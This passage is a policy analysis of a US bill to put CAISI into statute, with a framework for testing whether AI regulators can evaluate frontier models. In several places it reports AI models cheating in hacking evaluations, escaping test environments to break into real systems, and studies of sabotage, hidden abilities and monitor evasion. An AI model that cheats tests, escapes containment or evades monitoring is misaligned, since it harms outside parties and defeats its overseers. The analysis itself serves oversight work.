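
The bill lets the Commerce Secretary hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules on appointment, grading and salary, but it allows the Secretary to appoint "not more than 15 personnel" this way.

Read literally, the word "subsection" at the end of that sentence could extend the limit to the centre's whole staff, because the first of the subsection's two paragraphs covers all its "officers and employees". The drafters almost certainly meant only the specially paid experts, since the limit appears in the paragraph about them. Changing "subsection" to "paragraph" would make this clear.

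The experts' basic pay can be as high as the Vice President's salary (3 U.S.C. § 104), roughly $290,000 in 2026. This is over $90,000 more than the general federal pay cap, but well under the $500,000 median that Mahmood cites for software engineers at AI companies. Paying all 15 experts the maximum instead of the general cap would add about $1.4 million a year before benefits, which the centre could afford even on a $20 million budget.

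Whether 15 experts are too few depends on the budget. In a centre of 44 people, they would be a third of the staff, which is reasonable. With $100 million, the centre could employ about 219 people at the same rates, and 15 experts would be 7% of them. A negotiator who wins more money should also raise the limit, or set it as a share of technical posts.

### The director

The Secretary must establish the centre within 60 days of enactment and appoint a director within three months. The director must have "the experience" and be "qualified to provide advice and leadership" for the job, but the text does not specify what kind of experience.

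The deadline applies only to the first appointment, so appointing the CAISI director who lasted only days in April 2026 would have satisfied the clause. The bill sets no term of office, requires no reasons for a dismissal and does not limit how long an acting director may serve. The general federal limits on acting officials would not apply, because this post does not need Senate confirmation.

Some of the centre's work depends on filling this post quickly. Within 180 days, the centre must publish a definition of the "covered" AI systems it will test. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) left that definition to the head of NIST, acting through the director. The substitute requires them to coordinate it with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the government's cybersecurity agency, which have information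 about foreign threats that CAISI lacks. But the bill does not specify who decides if they disagree, so a dispute could delay the definition, and most of the testing duties depend on it.

### Regulatory powers and the five-year expiry

Subsection (g) states that the new law "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and subsection (k) ends the whole law after five years. Congress could still give the centre powers through another law at any time, so the two subsections do not create a five-year ban on regulation.

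The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* goes further than the bill's text when it describes the bill as "prohibiting" the centre from exercising regulatory authority. The bill does not grant the centre that authority, but it does not forbid another law from doing so. This difference would matter if Congress later put the centre in charge of licensing auditors.

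A less noticeable clause restricts other regulators more. If a company gives CAISI information, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the company's related activity. Suppose a developer gives CAISI internal test results showing that its safeguards against biological misuse fail. New York's new AI office could not use those results against the developer, though it could still act on evidence it found elsewhere. It is unclear whether the ban also covers CAISI's own findings from testing a model that the developer supplied.

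The ban makes sense because CAISI would still test American models through "voluntary" agreements, and a developer will share less if its answers may lead to a fine. A negotiator should ask for an exception for imminent danger to life, which would keep most of the developer's incentive to share.

The expiry clause also needs revision, because it would end the special pay authority and the confidentiality rules on the same day as the centre's legal basis. An engineer recruited in the fourth year could not count on that salary beyond the fifth, and companies might withhold information in the last months. A fixed end date is still useful because it makes Congress review a body whose subject changes quickly. The bill could require a review a year before that date and keep the pay and confidentiality rules in force afterwards for existing staff and data.

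### What the committee changed

The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, the official record of the session on 25 June, describes the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". The original bill required the director to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices it helped to develop, and the substitute dropped this duty, which is more than a technical change. NIST's laboratories can still publish them, so the loss may be small in practice, but a reader who relied on the official description could easily miss it.

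Members then added, by voice vote, work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. These are sensible subjects, and the last could become one of the centre's most important tasks, but members added no money or posts for any of them. The same day, the committee approved six other bills that would give NIST new work on AI or data centres, from a database of AI flaws to better measurement of energy use. Several of these bills would draw on the same specialists.

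Four amendments failed to reach a vote because their sponsors withdrew them:

| Sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Obernolte | Raise the authorization to $100 million a year |
| Obernolte | Let the centre hire as many technical experts as its duties require |
| Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat | Authorize appropriations and the repayment of loans |
| Foushee | Add assessments of AI and child safety |

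Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew a proposed increase, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure but that he expected it to be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin supported a higher sum and promised to work on it with the sponsors, but wanted to authorize the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill".

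Obernolte's decision to withdraw the funding amendment was reasonable. A larger authorization would have provided no money by itself, and a fivefold increase could have lost the bill its unanimous vote. Losing a vote on $100 million would have been worse than withdrawing, since opponents could have cited the defeat whenever the question came back. Withdrawing kept the question open, and Obernolte obtained a public commitment from the chairman. He also knew he had support from the other party, because Lofgren said she would have backed the increase.

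Obernolte's position grew stronger after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. At a hearing the next day, in July, he put the centre's needs at close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop, but he named no sum.

The case for withdrawing the amendment on experts is weaker. Lifting the limit on appointments would have committed no money, and the Secretary could still have chosen to hire only 15. Some members may have objected to unlimited exceptions from the pay scale, but a compromise of 30 or 40 posts would have met that concern without a long negotiation.

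Delay is also risky because Babin's promise isn't binding. If party leaders attach the committee's version to a larger bill late at night, its figures of $20 million and 15 experts will become law. A sponsor who withdraws an amendment should ask for a date by which the chairman will propose a number and have the replacement text ready.

### The two other texts

Two other proposals would put CAISI into statute. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3952, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

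| Clause | H.R. 9363 as amended | Great American AI Act draft | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to establish the centre | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum |
| Specially paid experts | 15 for the centre | No limit | 30 for the whole of NIST |
| Pay ceiling | Vice President's salary | Vice President's salary | NIST's existing ceiling |
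| Director | Within 3 months of enactment | Within 3 months of the centre's establishment | None of its own; NIST's director is responsible |
| New powers | None | Licensing auditors and setting fees | No new enforcement power |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 3 years | None |
| Last known step | Committee approval, 25 June | Discussion draft; part of it introduced separately in July | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, 26 February |

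The draft by Obernolte and Trahan offers the most money, and its funding clause has other strengths. The centre could keep appropriated money until it is spent. It could also charge large developers and licensed auditors for its costs and spend the fees "without further appropriation". But the draft gives the director 27 duties, including listing occupations that need AI training and studying how AI could help combat fraud. The centre's three-year life is also short for a body that has to recruit specialists and set up a licensing system.

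By contrast, S. 3952 has no end date, so it would give CAISI the most secure existence, but it lists 17 functions and specifies no amount to fund them. It would double the present limit on expert posts to 30 and extend NIST's power to fill them to the end of 2035. CAISI would have to share those posts with every other NIST laboratory, and might get fewer than the 15 that H.R. 9363 reserves for it.

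A good compromise could take the permanent basis from the Senate bill, the money and fees from the draft, and the shorter list of duties from H.R. 9363. It would still need a better clause on the director, because none of the three protects that post.

None of the three appeared close to passage in early December 2026. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists no step for H.R. 9363 after the committee vote. In August, Modern Action, a site that explains bills to voters, still showed that vote as the latest action, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. The Senate bill has no known action after its referral to committee.

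The Great American AI Act never advanced as one bill. On 23 July, its sponsors moved the rules on frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill, H.R. 9925, includes audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic supporter, was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Splitting a package this way can leave the duties in one bill and the money in another, so a negotiator should check that any bill that creates the audits also funds staff to read them.

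Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to start again. The same House committee approved an earlier bill, H.R. 9497, by voice vote in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

### What a statute could have prevented

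CAISI's difficult 2026 is a practical test of the bill. The clearest gain would be that no administration could lawfully close the centre for five years after enactment. An administration also couldn't rename it by itself, as the administration did in autumn 2026 to put "Super Intelligence" in its title.

H.R. 9363 would not guarantee CAISI's funding. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Only an appropriation or a separate source of income can increase it, so the fee clause in the Great American draft matters more than that draft's larger authorization.

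A statute could have made it harder to fire the first director in April, for example by setting a four-year term and requiring that Congress get written reasons before a dismissal. Such protections may not hold. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. A law could not have kept the second director, who resigned after a few months. It could only have limited how long the head of NIST filled both jobs.

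The halt to published evaluations is the problem a statute could best address. On 2 June an executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. A week later, the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that its reports on security flaws in Chinese models helped American companies avoid unsafe products. ABC News found in November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

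The committee's substitute appeared about two weeks after those first reports, yet it provides only that the director "may" publish an evaluation, so the director could lawfully stop publishing them altogether. Secrecy is sometimes right, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. The law could require that a summary of every evaluation be made public within 90 days and that the full version go privately to the responsible committees. The president could still classify the details, but Congress would know that a test had taken place and what it found.

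The reporting line is the hardest part to regulate. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought closer contact could bring the centre more influence and money. The officials' account does not show that anyone altered a result.

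H.R. 9363 would give the centre more regular contact with the White House. It guarantees the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and lets the centre send its assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would help a small office whose warnings might otherwise stop at the Commerce Department. White House officials could also use this contact to press the centre to change its findings. No law can prevent that, but a statute can require a named scientist to sign each technical finding, keep a record of any change that officials outside the centre request, and show that record to Congress. The bill's only safeguard is that publications must follow NIST's internal review process as far as the director finds this "practicable and appropriate".

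### A checklist of clauses

The same questions apply to bills in other countries. They are easiest to answer by comparing the current bill with its earlier version, because a deleted clause is hard to notice in the current text alone.

| Clause | Question to ask | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Must the body exist even if no new money comes? | "Subject to the availability of appropriations" |
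| Money | Does the law provide money or only permit it? | A flat authorized sum with no minimum |
| Tasks | How many staff does each duty need, and how often must they perform it? | Late amendments that add duties but no posts |
| Systems covered | Who defines them, and by when? | Several agencies must agree and nobody can settle a dispute |
| Access to models | Can staff demand a model, or must the developer agree? | Voluntary agreements are the only route |
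| Special posts | What share of the technical staff can receive higher pay? | A fixed number that does not grow with the budget |
| Pay ceiling | How does it compare with outside offers? | A link to an official's salary, with no regular pay survey |
| Hiring | Who may apply, and how long will it take to fill a post? | No exception from general civil service rules |
| Head of the body | What happens after a dismissal or resignation? | A deadline for the first appointment only |
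| Outside testing | Can the body's own staff repeat the tests? | The body receives a summary without the records |
| Publication | What must the body publish, and who can stop it? | "May", or "as the Director determines appropriate" |
| Use of findings | Can a regulator act on a danger that the tests reveal? | A ban on using company information, with no emergency exception |
| Political contact | Who signs the findings, and who sees requested changes? | A direct line to political leaders, with no record of what they ask for |
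| Reports to the legislature | Do they list filled technical posts, vacancies and tests run? | Only budgets, goals and general trends |
| Expiry | What happens to staff, pay and confidential data on the last day? | Every protection ends at once, with no earlier review |

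## Testing whether a regulator can evaluate a frontier model

A bill could do well on every question in that checklist and still produce a regulator that cannot evaluate a model, because the checklist covers what the law provides and not what the staff can do with it. Headcounts have the same weakness. A legislature can judge the staff by their results instead, using four levels of ability:

| Level | What the staff can do | Evidence that would show it |
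|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Find the gaps in a developer's safety report | Faults that the developer later corrected or conceded |
| Reproduction | Repeat the developer's test and get the same result, or explain the difference | Both sets of figures, with the model version and the number of attempts |
| Design | Build a test that the developer has not seen | A test that tells stronger models from weaker ones, with its limits stated |
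| Pace | Do all this before release, for most new frontier models | Dates of access, result and release for every model, including those the regulator missed |

The levels apply to one risk at a time. A regulator may have staff who design excellent hacking tests but nobody who can criticize a developer's biology report, and a single overall grade would hide that gap.

Some of what a regulator does is poor evidence that it can evaluate a model. A regulator can send a developer fifty questions without understanding the developer's report, or "reproduce" a result with too few attempts to test it. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds at a task 40% of the time. If that figure is right, a regulator that makes 20 attempts will usually get a success rate between 19% and 61%, because of chance. With 200 attempts, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%. A regulator that stops at 20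 could therefore seem to confirm a figure that is far from the true rate.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The best public evidence of a government body designing its own test comes from AISI, which tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The builders of its earlier ranges planted a weakness for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted weakness. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The test measured whether three OpenAI models could break into the network without human help.

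| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range separated the oldest model from the two newer ones, as a good test should. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about one time in twenty.

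The successful test runs cost roughly $7,000 in total, assuming the average run cost about as much as the median one. But the range took five months to design, build and secure. If five people had worked on it full time, their work would have cost about $950,000 at the Institute for Progress' rate per employee. A regulator with money for computing but not for staff to build tests would therefore have no tests to run.

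The test conditions limit what the result means. AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use because the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can either develop working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal. Results from one simulated network are reasonable evidence of the second ability but little evidence of the first. AISI's test still adds more than repeating OpenAI's own tests would, because a flaw in those tests would not carry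 over to a network that someone else built.

The testing depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off, though no British law required it to. The December results do not compare developers, but AISI says it expects to test other companies' models in future.

A developer also decides which version of a model the AI Security Institute (AISI) sees. In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version from Anthropic. AISI reported that the newer version did better and was the first model to complete both of the ranges then in use. A law could require developers to certify that the version they submit is at least as capable as the one they release, and to resubmit a model after improving it.

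AISI met the standard for pace with GPT-6.2 Astra, at least for hacking. It tested the model from 10 to 13 November, days before the launch, although the results became public only about two weeks after it. Keeping up this pace will be difficult. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated that it was doubling every eight months. At the faster rate, the length roughly doubles in the time it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two heads, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

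### AISI's other work in 2026

AISI's publications cover more than hacking. During 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and it attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. It also tested a proposed safeguard for biological models with public weights, which removes dangerous material from the training data. The safeguard worked, but further training by a user might undo it. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. This is useful evidence that AISI can scrutinize results, because a team that looked only at scores would have counted the cheating as success.

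According to The Decoder, AISI uses a set of 95 shorter hacking tasks, and two security firms helped build the advanced ones. The publications alone therefore cannot show how much AISI could design without contractors.

Its record also includes a serious containment failure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test. In nine of 43 runs, the model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Although AISI caught the problem itself and published an account within about a week, any assessment of a regulator should cover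 the security of its tests as well as their quality.

### What the EU AI Office has done with its powers

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, as Christoph explains. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access to a model is itself grounds for a fine.

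WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses its questions with a developer before using formal powers. Its first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Starting with dialogues may be a good use of a small staff, since the Office can avoid an investigation if the developer fixes the problem after a conversation. But outsiders see neither the questions nor the answers, so they cannot tell whether the Office's staff noticed anything missing from the answers.

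The known formal steps are requests for information, so there is no public evidence that the Office can reproduce a test. The Act's procedure for commitments could provide better evidence. If a developer offers to address a systemic risk during a dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. Unlike a commitment to "strengthen evaluation processes", a commitment to repeat a named test with more attempts would suggest that somebody at the Office had understood the original test.

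### A gap in the law or a gap in staff

OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incident. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers anything that happens in a pre-release test. The AI Office could reply that the Article 55 duty would make little sense if it did not apply during development.

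The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it is also unclear whether this applies. The phrase suggests a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed trial. Whether OpenAI had to report what happened is uncertain too, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and lawyers could disagree about whether a break-in at a software host qualifies.

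Timing was a separate obstacle, because the incident came days before the Office's enforcement powers began. Those powers are now in force, but the uncertainty about pre-release testing would be an obstacle again in the next escape.

More engineers would not resolve any of these questions, while a clearer law would not help the Office to run a test. A legislator can tell the two kinds of gap apart by asking whether the regulator could have acted if it had twice the staff:

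| Situation | Can the Office demand access? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model released since 2 August 2025 | Yes, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk | More evaluators |
| Model released before that date | Doubtful, because developers generally have until August 2027 to comply | Time, or an earlier deadline |
| Model still in pre-release testing | Unclear | An amendment or a court ruling, then evaluators |

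The last case matters most for the pace standard. A regulator whose powers begin at release cannot require a test before release, however quickly its staff work. An amendment could cover models in testing once they pass a set level of computing power, and require developers to report any escape from a test environment within days. Companies would object that this exposes unfinished products to inspection. The amendment could partly address that objection by limiting the Office to questions of containment until the developer decides to release the model.

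### CAISI before and after the halt

CAISI was also designing tests before officials told it to stop publishing. In late 2024 its predecessor and AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks, some of which it had built with universities and other agencies.

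DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them. Open-weight models are a good way to judge a testing body, because other experts can download the same model and check the findings. But CAISI could begin testing only after release, when the model was already available to everyone.

CAISI continued some testing after the halt in June 2026. In late July, Britain's AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. American legislators could therefore learn about CAISI's work from AISI's publications. CAISI may have done a great deal more testing since then, or very little, because outsiders cannot tell whether it has stopped testing or only stopped publishing.

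### What judging a developer's evidence takes

A regulator that cannot yet run tests will depend on critically reviewing developers' claims, which is also hard to do well. In October, METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That part makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably prevent most of the harm. Few lawyers or general auditors could review such claims, because a reviewer has to know how companies train models, how monitoring fails and how a model might behave differently under test.

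In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an equally skilled reader of the public version would have missed this.

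The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but not whether it described the underlying records correctly. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR (2026) had more evidence for an earlier review, because Anthropic answered over two dozen of its questions and METR had its own measurements of several Claude models. A regulator that runs even a few tests of its own can likewise compare a developer's claims with evidence the developer did not produce.

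An evaluator can get more access without the public learning more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). In November METR published a high-access study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

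Anthropic's August report shows how much a redaction can matter. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public version would have had little reason to ask whether the speed-up was larger than reported.

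Even a developer that wants to disclose everything may not know about every incident in its records. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. No regulator could read that many, but its staff could ask how the search worked, plant a few known cases in the records and check whether the search finds them.

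METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and a statute could require a regulator to do the same. The statute could also bar developers from vetoing the regulator's conclusions. Developers would still have a fair claim to protect trade secrets, so the law could require that redacted evidence go to a committee in private.

### Existing scoring schemes

Most schemes for comparing regulators do not test their ability. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* compares the policies of seven countries and the EU. It scores each commitment on an ordered scale and links every score to a specific provision so that readers can check it. It deliberately excludes a country's actual computing power and AI workforce, which is fair to countries with small AI industries. But because it scores only commitments, it would rank a hypothetical body with a perfect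 statute and no staff above AISI, which has no statute.

Assessments of regulators in older fields come closer to testing results. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities on eight elements. It scores legislation, qualified technical staff and the inspection of companies separately, so a low score points to either the law or the workforce as the weakness. The World Health Organization rates medicines regulators on a four-level maturity scale, and its assessors examine laboratory testing among other functions.

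AI has no equivalent yet, and the older schemes would not transfer easily. Their assessors compare an authority with settled international standards, and a round of assessments can take years, but an AI regulator's tests may be out of date within months. An audit of an AI regulator should therefore concentrate on what its staff can do with an unfamiliar model and skip most of the paperwork.

### Commissioning a confidential test

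Unless a testing body chooses to disclose them, outsiders cannot see the models it requested but did not get, the tests that failed, the warnings it gave a developer in private, or the wording it later softened. Publishing everything would be a poor solution because developers could then train their models on the tests.

A legislature could instead commission a confidential practical examination, much as accreditation bodies send laboratories samples whose contents only the examiners know. AISI has already used a similar method in research. In late 2025 it published the results of an "auditing game", an exercise to find out which of ten methods could catch a model that was hiding its abilities. An examination of a regulator might have four parts:

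| Part | Task | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Review a realistic developer's report with ten planted faults, in two weeks | At least eight faults found, with few false alarms |
| Reproduction | Measure a model whose success rate the examiners already know | A result within an agreed margin |
| Design | Build a test for an unfamiliar danger, in twelve weeks | The test ranks three prepared models in the right order |
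| Pace | Evaluate a model that arrives without notice, in ten working days | A finding that a minister or court could use |

The planted faults should resemble real ones, such as a test run on an older version of the model or a success rate based on only ten attempts. A pass mark of eight out of ten separates good teams from mediocre ones fairly well. If the faults are equally hard to spot, a team that typically catches 90% of faults will pass 93% of the time, while one that catches half will pass about 5% of the time. The test should also limit false alarms, because otherwise a team could pass by objecting to every paragraph.

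The examiners would supply the models, computing and records, so the result would depend on the regulator's staff and methods, not on a developer's refusal to give access or a gap in the law. A regulator that passed but still had no record of useful evaluations would probably need better powers of access.

Finding examiners would be harder than writing the tasks, because the best-qualified examiners work for AI developers, for private testers who might want the regulator's contracts, or for the regulator itself. A foreign institute could examine the regulator, but two institutes that examined each other might both be lenient. A panel drawn from a foreign institute, a national laboratory and a university would reduce that risk, and each member should declare any payments from developers.

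The responsible committee would receive the full results in private. The public would get one line for each risk, with the level the regulator had reached and the date. Opponents might use a bad result to argue for abolishing the regulator, which would give its managers a reason to resist the examination or rehearse for it. After a bad result, the law could require a recovery plan and a second examination within a year before the legislature considers any cut. It should also require new tasks for each examination, because staff who have seen the planted faults once will find them again.
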